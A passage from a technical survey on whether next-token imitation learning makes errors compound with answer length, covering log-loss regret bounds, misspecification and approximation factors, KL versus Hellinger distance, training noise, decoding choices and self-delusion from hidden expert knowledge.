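This is a different kind of quadratic growth from the one in H²ε. For a fixed number of trajectories, the regret grows only linearly with H, so the learner loses the same share of the available reward at every H. The table shows the difference for a learner with shared parameters and dense reward. Constants are omitted, and L stands for log|Π|.

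| Analysis | Regret | Trajectories needed to lose at most one point | Trajectories needed to lose at most 1% of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older bound, deterministic expert | H²L/n | H²L | 100HL |
| Log loss, deterministic expert | HL/n | HL | 100L |
| Log loss, varying expert | H√(L/n) | H²L | 10,000L |

A fixed loss in points no longer requires H² trajectories if no single action matters too much. Let μ̃ be the most that one action can raise or lower the expert's expected reward. Unlike μ, it also counts actions better than the expert's usual choice. Since σ² is at most μ̃²H, a small μ̃ reduces the requirement to order H. For an agent with fifty errands worth a point each, σ² is at most 12.5 if success on one errand has no effect on the others. If all fifty depend on a choice made at the start, σ² can be as high as 625, which makes the main term of the bound about seven times as large.

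### Which result describes a language model?

The table below combines the main upper bounds from two tables by Foster and colleagues, one for deterministic experts and one for varying experts. L₁ is the logarithm of the number of candidates for a single step.

| Scoring | Deterministic expert, separate policy per step | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Varying expert, shared parameters |
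|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | RHL₁/n | RL/n | R√(L/n) |
| Dense reward | H²L₁/n | HL/n | H√(L/n) |

A language model trained on human text and judged by one pass-or-fail score per answer belongs in the top right cell, with R = 1. Its regret is at most of order √(L/n), which doesn't grow with the length of the answer if L stays fixed. A student trained on the answers of a teacher that always outputs its most likely token belongs in the top middle cell. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) summarizes the results using only the dense-reward rates, HL/n and H√(L/n). For a pass-or-fail task, the factor of H in both rates becomes 1.

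So next-token training doesn't mathematically force errors to compound. Foster and colleagues expect that the error growth seen in practice comes from difficulty learning the expert's distribution, for example because of the network's architecture or how it is optimized. But the guarantee requires the model class to contain the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if it doesn't, a factor of H can return even with unlimited data. It also matters that tokens are discrete. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that behavior cloning's errors can grow exponentially with length.

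Another limit is that regret compares the learner with whoever produced the data, mistakes included. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the learner with a clean expert whose recorded actions each have probability η of being replaced by noise. Once η exceeds about 1/H, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with H, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. With 1% noise, only about 1 in 23,000 recordings of 1,000 tokens has no noise.

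### What the experiments found

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training an expert network, recording its behavior and training a second network from scratch on the recordings. Both networks had the same design, which ensured that the class contained the expert. They rescaled rewards so that the expert's total reward averaged at most 1 at every length H. With this scaling, a quadratic penalty would have made regret rise in proportion to H.

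In Walker2d, a simulation of a two-legged walker, regret stayed about the same as H went from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game BeamRider, it fell slightly. The authors suggest that longer recordings helped because they contain more examples of the expert's actions. Both experts were deterministic, so these results don't test the slower rate for experts whose choices vary. They also don't show that log loss kept regret flat, because training on squared error worked about as well in Walker2d.

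The experiment closest to language modeling gave a different result. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 transformer with six layers to complete sequences of three kinds of brackets. For example, "([" can be completed with "])" but not with ")]". A completed sequence scored 1 if it was valid and 0 otherwise. Regret rose as the completions got longer, even though the number of training sequences was held fixed.

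The paper argues that this doesn't contradict the theorem, because longer bracket sequences are harder to complete and need a more complex expert. The class of candidates then has to grow too, so log|Π| rises with H even though the transformer shares its parameters across steps. The evidence is the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices, a quantity that appears in some bounds on how well neural networks generalize. Its logarithm rose with H for the bracket task, but rose much less in a simple driving game, where regret also increased only slightly with length.

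This pattern fits the paper's explanation, but the evidence is weak. It consists of an indirect measure of complexity in two tasks, and complexity and length changed together. The paper estimates the Hellinger distance itself only for Walker2d, at a single length, so it does not check directly that the distance grew in the bracket task. It also does not vary the length in that task while keeping the expert the same, as it does in Walker2d and BeamRider. Without such a test, the rise could also come from difficulties in training the second network, which would have the same effect on a user who needs long answers.

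## What happens when the model cannot match its source exactly?

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for log loss assumes realizability, meaning that some candidate model matches the expert exactly. This is doubtful for language, because the expert behind a pretraining corpus is everyone who wrote the text, and a model has a fixed number of parameters. When no candidate matches exactly, the model class is called misspecified.

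The scaling laws that researchers fit to training runs suggest that misspecification is normal. In Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the loss per token of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens is

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where E is the loss that no model can avoid and the other constants come from the fit. With unlimited data the term in D disappears, but the term in N does not. If the fitted curve holds that far out, a model of fixed size keeps some excess loss forever.

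A small student trained on a large teacher has the same problem. Busbridge and colleagues trained students on teachers' probabilities, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The KL divergence between teacher and student rose as the teacher got better, and past some point a better teacher produced a worse student. They attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, which covers both the functions the student can represent and those its training can find. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that earlier work also found a capacity gap in students trained on written reasoning, but had not examined how much it matters in realistic use.

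Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took about 84,000 strings and compared the next-token probabilities of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, with how often each token followed those strings in the training data. A model that could represent any next-token distribution would minimize its training loss by matching these frequencies. The match was almost perfect on 20% of the strings, with a total variation distance of at most 0.0056, but the probabilities and frequencies differed widely on a long tail of others.

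One possible cause is the model's last layer. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from a much shorter vector, so it cannot produce every combination of distributions. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that this limit is weaker than it looks, because the layer can still give the most likely token its correct probability. Izzo also found that a fit restricted only by the last layer came much closer to the sampled frequencies than any trained model did. Noise in the frequencies and imperfect optimization explain some of the remaining mismatch, so we can't tell from the measurements how close the best possible Pythia model could get.

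### Competing with the best model in the class

Without realizability, a learner can at most be expected to do nearly as well as the best candidate available. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore study guarantees of the form

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big)\;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_{\mathrm{H}}^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\big)+\varepsilon(n),$$

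where π̂ is the learned policy and ε(n) shrinks to zero as the number of trajectories n grows. C is the approximation factor, which limits how many times worse than the best candidate the learned model may be, given unlimited data. Under realizability the minimum is zero and C makes no difference.

On a score between 0 and 1, the lost reward is at most the square root of the squared Hellinger distance. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001, it loses at most 1 percentage point. The learned model's squared distance may be up to C times larger, so with C = 100 it could lose up to 10 points. With C = 10,000 the bound is 100 points, the full range of the score, and guarantees nothing.

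### Why log loss can select a much worse model

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C can grow in proportion to H for log loss. Their construction has only two candidates, A and B, and an expert with one correct answer to each prompt. In an example with 1,000-token answers, candidate A is always right except on a rare kind of prompt, one in 10,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of 0.1. Candidate B is right on those prompts but gets the first token wrong one time in five on a common kind that makes up 23% of all prompts.

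A fails on 0.01% of prompts and B fails on 4.6%, but training selects B because its average log loss is lower. A's log loss on a rare prompt adds up to about 2,300 over 1,000 tokens, which comes to an average of 0.23 over all prompts, compared with 0.05 for B. More data makes training more certain to select B.

In this construction, C is of order H log W, where W is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for a token and a candidate's (10 in the example). If A gave probability zero to a single token in a rare answer, its loss would be infinite, and B could be arbitrarily bad and still be chosen. Log loss would then have no finite approximation factor. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when W is bounded, C is at most of order H log W, except that it also grows as the allowed chance of failure shrinks. They remove that dependence by training models on separate parts of the data and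 choosing among them with a more robust test.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model with a single parameter θ, between 0 and 1, shared across all prompts and positions. Tokens are 0 or 1. A rare prompt has probability 1/H, and its answer is always H ones. The answer to the common prompt is H flips of a fair coin. The model makes the next token a 1 with probability σ(θ) after the rare prompt and σ(θ/√H) after the common one, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

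When H = 10,000, the rare prompt has probability 0.0001. At θ = 0, the model flips a fair coin after either prompt, which is exactly right for the common prompt but badly wrong for the rare one. Since squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 2, the total error is at most 0.0002. No other value of θ makes the error noticeably smaller.

At θ = 1, the probability of a 1 after the common prompt is 0.5025 instead of 0.5. For one flip this is a squared Hellinger distance of only about 0.000006, but over 10,000 independent flips it becomes

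$$2\left(1-e^{-1/32}\right)\approx 0.06,$$

which is about 300 times the error at θ = 0.

Maximum likelihood nevertheless selects θ = 1, because the total loss falls all the way from θ = 0 to θ = 1. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the log loss on the common prompt by 0.125, but lowers it on the rare prompt from about 6,930 to 3,130, a reduction of 0.38 after weighting by 1/10,000. The probability of the correct answer to the rare prompt rises from about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ to 10⁻¹³⁶⁰, so the model will still never produce it.

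| For H = 10,000 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 (maximum likelihood) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger distance from the source | 0.0002 | 0.06 |
| Largest possible loss on a score from 0 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence from source to model | 0.69 | 0.44 |

The loss is 0.20, for example, if an answer to the common prompt passes when it has at most 5,012 ones, because the source then passes about 60% of the time and the fitted model about 40%. As H grows, the best error falls as 2/H while the fitted model's error stays near 0.06, so the approximation factor grows in proportion to H.

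The amplification in this example arises because a badly predicted answer can add an amount of order H to the log loss but counts only once toward the error of the generated text. Exposure bias is not involved, because each token is independent of the ones before it. A wrong token therefore cannot make the next more likely to be wrong or lead the model into unfamiliar contexts. The example also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

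### Can a different training method do better?

Rohatgi and colleagues show that C can be a constant if computing power is unlimited. They use the ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares candidates in pairs. For each recorded answer, it takes the ratio of the two candidates' probabilities for the whole answer and converts it to a number between −1 and 1. It averages these numbers for each pair, then selects the candidate whose worst comparison is the best. In the coin example, the rare prompt can contribute at most 0.0001 to the average comparison between θ = 0 and θ = 1, while the common prompt contributes about 0.03 in favor of θ = 0.

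The ρ-estimator is impractical for large models because judging any candidate requires searching for its strongest rival. A simpler idea is to keep next-token training but replace the log loss with another per-token loss. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this can't bring C below order H in general. Their theorem covers every method that chooses the policy one step at a time, using the expert's exact probabilities up to that step and the method's own earlier choices. The same limit therefore applies to some online imitation methods, such as the one that trains a separate policy for each step on states the learner has reached.

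This theorem has two weaknesses when applied to language models. It assumes separate parameters for each step, and the best candidate's error in the construction is only 2^(−H). For a thousand-token answer, that is about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is negligible even when multiplied by a thousand. The order-H result for log loss itself has neither weakness, as the coin example shows.

Distillation allows another approach because the teacher's probabilities are available. Rohatgi and colleagues analyze an objective that averages the student's and teacher's probabilities for each whole answer before taking the logarithm. The student's loss on an answer can then exceed the teacher's by at most log 2 (about 0.69), however badly the student predicts it, and C is a constant. They do not know how to optimize this objective efficiently, even for simple models. Averaging the probabilities token by token is easier,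 but it removes only the dependence on W and leaves C at order H, up to logarithmic factors.

For autoregressive linear models, in which a softmax turns weighted, fixed features of the text into probabilities, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, or any other factor that grows more slowly than every power of H. The proof assumes that it is hard to recover hidden bits from noisy reports of whether various subsets of them contain an odd or even number of ones, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The proof does not apply to a learner that can see the expert's probabilities.

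That result did not rule out factors such as √H, and Jiang and colleagues have now found an efficient algorithm whose factor is of order √H or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller. In the coin example, this is a constant. The algorithm gives less weight to the few trajectories whose gradients would otherwise dominate training. They also prove that no efficient learner that must output a model from the class can guarantee a factor of lower order than √H regardless of the number of parameters. The proof assumes that randomized algorithms can't efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe.

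Both halves of the √H result are for a narrow family of models. These models have only two tokens and features fixed in advance, and bounds on their parameters keep every token's probability between about 0.12 and 0.88. They therefore can't give any 100-token answer a probability above about three in a million, whereas a language model often gives one token a probability close to 1.

### Does the problem disappear if error is measured in KL?

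Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of H comes from the choice of distance. The KL divergence over whole sequences, which log-loss training minimizes, is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each step, on text that the expert wrote:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*}\|\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi}\big)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi^*}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

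If both the learned model and the best candidate are judged by this measure, the approximation factor can be arbitrarily close to 1 at any length. The estimation error, which comes from learning from limited data, is of order H log|Π|/n, and Xu and colleagues prove that its growth with H is unavoidable. Their construction uses separate policies for each step, but the error grows similarly in Chen and colleagues' one-parameter class, where the steps share a parameter. Xu and colleagues consider this growth a good trade for an approximation factor near 1, because more data can reduce the estimation error but not the approximation factor.

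The theorem also assumes a bound on the log ratio of the expert's probability to the model's for each token. Without this bound, the best candidate's KL divergence can be infinite.

Even with the bound, a KL divergence close to the best possible may guarantee little about reward. In the coin example, θ = 1 has the lowest KL divergence of any candidate, so its approximation factor in KL is exactly 1. But that divergence is 0.44, and it stays above 0.31 however large H becomes, while the best squared Hellinger distance falls as 2/H. Xu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to convert KL into a bound on lost reward, which here is √(0.44/2), or 47 percentage points. The fitted model can actually lose 20 points, and the model at θ = 0 at most 0.01.

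Those 20 points are a difference in what the models generate, so the amplification is more than an artifact of the Hellinger distance, which is what Xu and colleagues suggest it is. Their result is still useful when the best KL divergence is small, because log-loss training then limits the lost reward at any length, given enough data. KL is also the natural measure for someone who cares about the probability a model gives to existing text, for example to compress it.

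### What the results say about transformers

Transformers are also trained on log loss, so a rare kind of text that they predict badly can pull their parameters away from values that suit common text. How much this matters depends on whether the same parameters have to fit both. In the coin example, a second parameter would let the model fit each prompt separately, and maximum likelihood would then reach an error of about 0.0002. A large transformer has billions of parameters and learns its own features, so it can separate many kinds of text that a model with fixed features could not. The risk is probably greater for a small model trained to imitate a large one.

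The hardness results apply to language models to different degrees. The √H lower bound assumes the learner must return a model from the linear class, and Jiang and colleagues note that an unrestricted generator could fit their hard cases easily. The cryptographic bound applies whatever kind of model the learner returns, so it also holds for a transformer class that contains those linear models, because a learner that competes with the best transformer also competes with the best linear model. But it shows only that some sources are hard to learn from. The sources in its proof have a cryptographic puzzle hidden in their text, which gives little reason to think that ordinary writing is hard in the same way.

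If the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.1 from the source, a guarantee of staying within 20 times that distance is empty, because the maximum is 2. This may be the usual case for long answers, where even a small excess loss per token adds up. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt whether this kind of guarantee is meaningful for pretraining. A large distance also does not necessarily mean poor performance, because it allows for every possible scoring rule, including one that counts the ones in a series of coin flips. A model can word its answers quite differently from its source and still solve just as many problems.

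Misspecification can make long answers worse even when C is 1, because the best achievable error may grow with length. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) replaced some of a model's layers with cheaper approximations. The model lost 3% of its accuracy on a benchmark with answers of about 1,500 tokens and 41% on one with answers of about 16,000. The paper attributes this to a roughly constant chance, 2 to 4 in 100,000 per token, that the answer goes off course. The longer benchmark is also harder, but a constant rate would hurt long answers even if training had found the best model in the class.

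## Which other assumptions hold for token-by-token generation?

The log-loss guarantee from Foster and colleagues depends on several other assumptions, even if some model in the class exactly matches the source of the training text.

| What the guarantee needs | What language models have | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Far more trajectories than the logarithm of the number of candidate models | Far fewer | The bound holds but is too large to be useful |
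| Actions that the learner can match exactly | Tokens | The assumption holds |
| Training that comes close to the lowest possible log loss | Noisy training that stops early | An extra error of unknown size |
| Answers sampled from the learned probabilities | Sometimes other decoding methods | The bound describes a different policy |
| An expert who sees only what the learner sees | Writers who know things their text leaves out | Little harm in predicting text, possible harm in acting |

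The guarantee also leaves open what counts as one step.

### Is there enough data for the size of the model?

The bound on the squared Hellinger distance is 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of whole trajectories. A billion parameters stored at 16 bits each can take 2^(16 billion) combinations of values, so log|Π| is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. The bound therefore falls below 0.1 only after about 2 × 10¹¹ trajectories. At 0.1, the model's pass-or-fail success rate could still be up to 32 percentage points below the source's.

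Real training sets are much smaller. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. At that ratio, a billion-parameter model would train on 20 billion tokens, or 20 million documents of a thousand tokens each. The bound on the distance would then be about 1,100, although the distance can never exceed 2. Fine-tuning only a million added parameters would require a thousandth as many trajectories, but that is still about 200 million.

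Counting every possible parameter setting makes the bound looser than necessary, because many trained models can be compressed. A tighter bound replaces log|Π| with log(1/P(h)), where P(h) is a weight given to model h before seeing the data. If models with short descriptions get more weight, this term is roughly the model's compressed size. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used this idea to obtain the first language-model bounds that beat random guessing. It treated each document as one observation, which required extreme compression, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

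Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treat each token as an observation instead. Tokens in a document depend on one another, but the proof needs only the distribution of each token given the text before it. With m tokens, the bound has the form

$$\text{expected loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h))+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

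where Δ is the range of the loss. Mixing a small amount of uniform guessing into the model's predictions keeps Δ finite.

This gave useful bounds for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, compressed to 2 bits per parameter. The bound was 4.28 bits per token for the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The larger model had a lower training loss but a weaker bound, because it takes more bits to describe.

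Finzi and colleagues tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In their worked example, the loss on new tokens exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). The training loss is about 2 nats, and random guessing gives about 11.

Both papers bound the loss on newly sampled next tokens, but only for contexts from the training data, so the bounds do not cover new contexts, including those the model writes itself. The bounds are also far too loose for whole answers. A gap of 1.8 nats per token adds up to 1,800 nats over a thousand tokens, while an excess of about 1 nat for the whole answer makes the reward guarantee useless. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from training contexts to full sequences is not fully understood.

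The log-loss theorem may still have the right form despite these numbers, because the effective complexity of a trained model may be much smaller than its parameter count suggests. Finzi and colleagues used the fall in the Pythia models' training loss to estimate how much information the models had absorbed, and found that it grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. If that trend continued, a model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, would absorb only ten times as much information. A bound based on this measure would therefore improve with scale, but it would still bound only the loss per token.

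### Why tokens are easier to imitate than steering angles

If an expert turns a steering wheel by 10 degrees and the learner turns it by 10.01, their actions differ, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, even though the car's path barely changes. A guarantee in terms of total variation or Hellinger distance is useless in this case. Tokens are discrete, so the learner can give a probability of 0.999 to exactly the token the expert would choose, which makes the total variation distance only 0.001.

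When actions are continuous, the outcome depends on whether small deviations grow. A deviation of one millionth that doubles at every step reaches about 1 after 20 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* proves that deviations can grow exponentially even when the expert acts smoothly and predictably and the system settles down if left alone.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert whose rule keeps that system stable but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart, so a learner that imitates the expert closely with a smooth, deterministic rule will destabilize one of them. In a 30-step simulation, random actions led to smaller final errors than the learned policies did.

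When actions are discrete, errors grow at most polynomially with length, so the exponential result does not apply to ordinary text. It could matter for a language model whose tokens represent continuous quantities, such as motor commands.

The proof also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. In text generation, the learner knows this exactly, because the chosen token is appended to the text. In some tasks, such knowledge lets a learner predict which states it will reach and return to states the expert demonstrated. With text, a learner that has left those states can't return to them, because each state contains its whole history. After "Three boxes of five", the learner knows what the text will be after any further token, but not what the expert would write next.

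Foster and colleagues' lower bound of order H/n holds even if the learner knows the transition rule. When the model uses tools, the learner no longer knows that rule completely, because blocks of outside text enter the state between responses, as *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out.

### What noisy training does to long rollouts

The guarantee assumes that training finds a model with nearly the lowest log loss. In practice, each update uses a small random batch of data, so the parameters keep shifting slightly.

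In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found that these shifts can matter a great deal. They trained networks to imitate a simulated two-legged walker for 1,000 steps and tested them throughout training. The imitation loss fell smoothly, but the reward swung widely, even between consecutive updates. The swings persisted when every update used fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Larger batches, smaller learning rates and averaging the parameters over many updates all reduced the swings, and averaging takes much less computation than the other two.

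When a language model samples from its learned probabilities, a small excess log loss over the whole answer guarantees that its answers resemble the expert's. A low loss does not guarantee this for the walker's trajectories, because its actions are continuous.

Block and colleagues also trained transformers with 270 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Models a few training updates apart sometimes continued the same story differently. In one example, a boy and his dog fight over a ball in one model's continuation, but share it in the continuation generated nine updates later. The researchers measured how much the texts differed, not how good they were, so this experiment does not show that errors accumulated.

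A later study, *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025), describes large swings in the quality of generated text during fine-tuning. Ordinary parameter averaging smooths these swings but slows learning, because old parameters make the average lag behind the current ones. The paper's corrected average removes this lag and scored higher on benchmarks than ordinary averaging or no averaging.

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Over the last fifth of training, the largest model's multiple-choice score averaged 50.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. Larger models' scores were not reliably steadier, but averaging the parameters helped at every size.

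But multiple-choice answers are very short, so these swings do not come from small errors growing over a long rollout. Similar noise appears in tests that involve no generation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a gain of 2.93 points at one checkpoint on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The average over six checkpoints was a loss of 0.28 points.

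Testing whether long answers amplify training noise would require comparing the noise's effect at different answer lengths. Averaging over checkpoints would make other studies of length more reliable. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that such averaging made comparisons between models more accurate on 28 of 30 tasks.

### Sampling and other ways of decoding

The TinyStories comparison used greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely token. Foster and colleagues' bound applies to the learned policy, which samples each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

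The difference between greedy decoding and sampling matters little if the expert always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Greedy decoding departs from that answer only if the model gives at least one of the answer's tokens a probability of one half or less, in which case sampling would depart from it at least half the time. Averaged over prompts, greedy decoding therefore disagrees with the expert at most twice as often as sampling does.

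When the expert's choices vary, the log-loss guarantee does not extend to greedy decoding, which can do worse or better than sampling. Suppose people answer a question with a single token, 40% of them correctly, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. A model that copies them perfectly is also right 40% of the time when sampled, but it is always wrong under greedy decoding. If 60% of people answer correctly, greedy decoding is always right.

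Greedy decoding can also change the length of the text. If a source ends its text with probability 10% after each sentence, a model that copies the source perfectly will never stop when decoded greedily.

Changing the temperature has a similar effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability and then rescales them to add up to 1. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, ordinary sampling never picks the less likely token in only about one in 23,000 answers. At a temperature of 0.5, that rises to about 90% of answers. This is a large improvement if the less likely tokens are mistakes, but it removes most of the variety a task needs if those tokens provide it.

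A developer can restore the guarantee by training a student on answers that a teacher generates with greedy decoding, because the bound then compares the student with the greedily decoded teacher.

### When the writer knew more than the text shows

The theorems assume that the expert's choices depend only on the state, which the learner also sees. The people who wrote a training corpus differ from one another and know things that their text doesn't mention, but neither fact is a problem for predicting text.

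Suppose half the authors use British spelling and half use American spelling. After "colour", a good model gives more probability to other British spellings, because the word is evidence about who is writing. By the chain rule, sampling one token at a time from these predictions produces each document with the same probability as picking an author at random and having them write it. The "expert" is then the mixture of all authors, and the model is right to use its own earlier words to predict the next one.

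Problems arise when something outside the text depends on what the author knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model is then trained on records of the expert's choices and their results. In those records, each box is opened half the time, and the opened box always holds the prize.

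When the model acts, it therefore picks a box at random. But every box opened in its training data held a prize, so the model then predicts a prize with certainty. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, the two relevant probabilities are

$$P(\theta=a\mid a)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\theta=a\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\tfrac12.$$

Conditioning on the action a is correct when the expert chose the box, but if someone chose it without knowing where the prize was, the correct probability is conditioned on do(a), the notation for such a choice. Ortega and colleagues call using the first probability in place of the second a self-delusion.

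When the model makes only one choice, it loses reward because it lacks the expert's knowledge. The delusion lowers the reward further only when the model has later choices to make. Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

If the model treats its own choice of a machine as though the expert had made it, the odds that this machine is the best go up by a factor of 6. A failure to pay should cut the odds to a third. Together, these double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in a machine each time it picks that machine, even when it doesn't pay. In one of the paper's sample runs, the model chose the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. When the calculation ignored the model's own choices and used only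 the payouts, all three sample runs moved toward the best machine.

Language models can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that guesses that a research paper was written by "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so a name in the training text is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model gives its own guess the same weight and may later repeat it as fact.

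More data or a larger model does not solve this problem, because the model already predicts the training text correctly. The problem is small if the prompt or later observations reveal what the expert knew, for example when the prompt includes the paper's title page.

Results from experiments on long tasks fit this explanation. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which errors in a model's history caused further errors, regardless of the model's size. The effect disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model performed better when it could see only its most recent turns. The shorter history may have helped by hiding past errors that the model would have treated as evidence of a careless writer, but it also gave the model less text to process, so this result does not establish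 the cause.

One remedy is to have an expert who knows the hidden fact label the learner's own trajectories, as in DAgger. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues tested this on a similar five-choice task in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). In some settings, a learner trained only on recordings repeated its first choice and was right one time in five, even after 2,000 steps. A learner trained on its own trajectories matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Their proof requires that the history eventually reveals the hidden fact and that the learner can recover from early mistakes.

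Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their real outcomes also removes the delusion, without an expert. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's text to its training data without such outcomes only reinforces its mistakes. Correcting the delusion from recordings alone takes further assumptions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use earlier parts of each trajectory to separate the expert's hidden knowledge from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. They tested their method on tasks with continuous actions.

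Mixed skill among authors causes a related problem when a user asks a model for a successful result. In a card game described by Douglas and colleagues, a player makes three choices between diamonds and hearts. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates the winners therefore usually starts with a heart, even though it would win every time if it started with a diamond. It wins two thirds of its games, compared with three eighths for the random players.

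### What counts as a step?

So far, H has mostly been the number of tokens, but *SeeUPO* (2026) describes a formulation in which a complete response is one action. A single answer of 1,000 tokens then has H = 1, so H and H² are equal.

Grouping tokens into longer steps does not make the task easier, because the error rate per step rises. If a model disagrees with the expert on one token in 100,000, it disagrees somewhere in about 1% of 1,000-token answers. With dense reward, the older bound H²ε limits the loss to 10 points out of 1,000, or 1% of the available reward. Grouping the same tokens into ten turns of 100 raises the error rate per step to about 0.001, and the bound becomes 0.1 points out of 10, which is also 1%.

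Foster and colleagues' log-loss bound doesn't contain H, so changing the unit used to count steps doesn't change the bound if the total reward stays the same. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that, for agents, the total reward is the same whether steps are counted in turns or tokens.

The unit does affect recoverability. If a step is one token, μ measures what happens when the expert takes over in the middle of a command. If a step is a whole turn, the expert takes over only after the command has run, when it may already have deleted a file.

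There is a good argument for counting turns rather than tokens when an agent uses tools. *CAPO* (2026) points out that the environment changes only when the agent completes an action, not each time it generates a token. *Let It Flow* (2025) divides an agent's output into chunks that each end in a tool call or the completion of the task, because most tokens have no outside effect. Reasoning steps are harder to count because nothing outside the text marks where each one ends.

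Measuring the same data in tokens and in turns can also give different results. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) notes that trajectories cut off at a fixed number of tokens contain different numbers of decisions. A thousand tokens might cover twenty short commands in one trajectory and two long scripts in another.

The choice matters most when researchers measure whether errors build up. If a model attempts the same problems using 5,000 tokens instead of 500 and succeeds just as often, its failure rate per token falls to a tenth, even though it is no more reliable.

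## Do errors build up with length in practice?

The best-known argument that errors must build up does not come from imitation learning. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued since at least 2023 that language models are "doomed" because they write one token at a time. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

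$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n.$$

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. The formula assumes that errors occur independently and at the same rate at every token, and that later text cannot correct them. LeCun states the independence assumption himself on a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

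People sometimes confuse LeCun's formula, which predicts how often an answer is fully correct, with the quadratic bound, H²ε, which limits lost reward. The task in which one mistake loses everything satisfies both of LeCun's premises, and for small e its chance of failure grows linearly with length while its expected loss grows quadratically. A constant risk per step can therefore produce different curves, depending on whether one measures failures or lost reward. It is clearer for experiments to test whether the risk per step stays constant, rises or falls as a task goes on.

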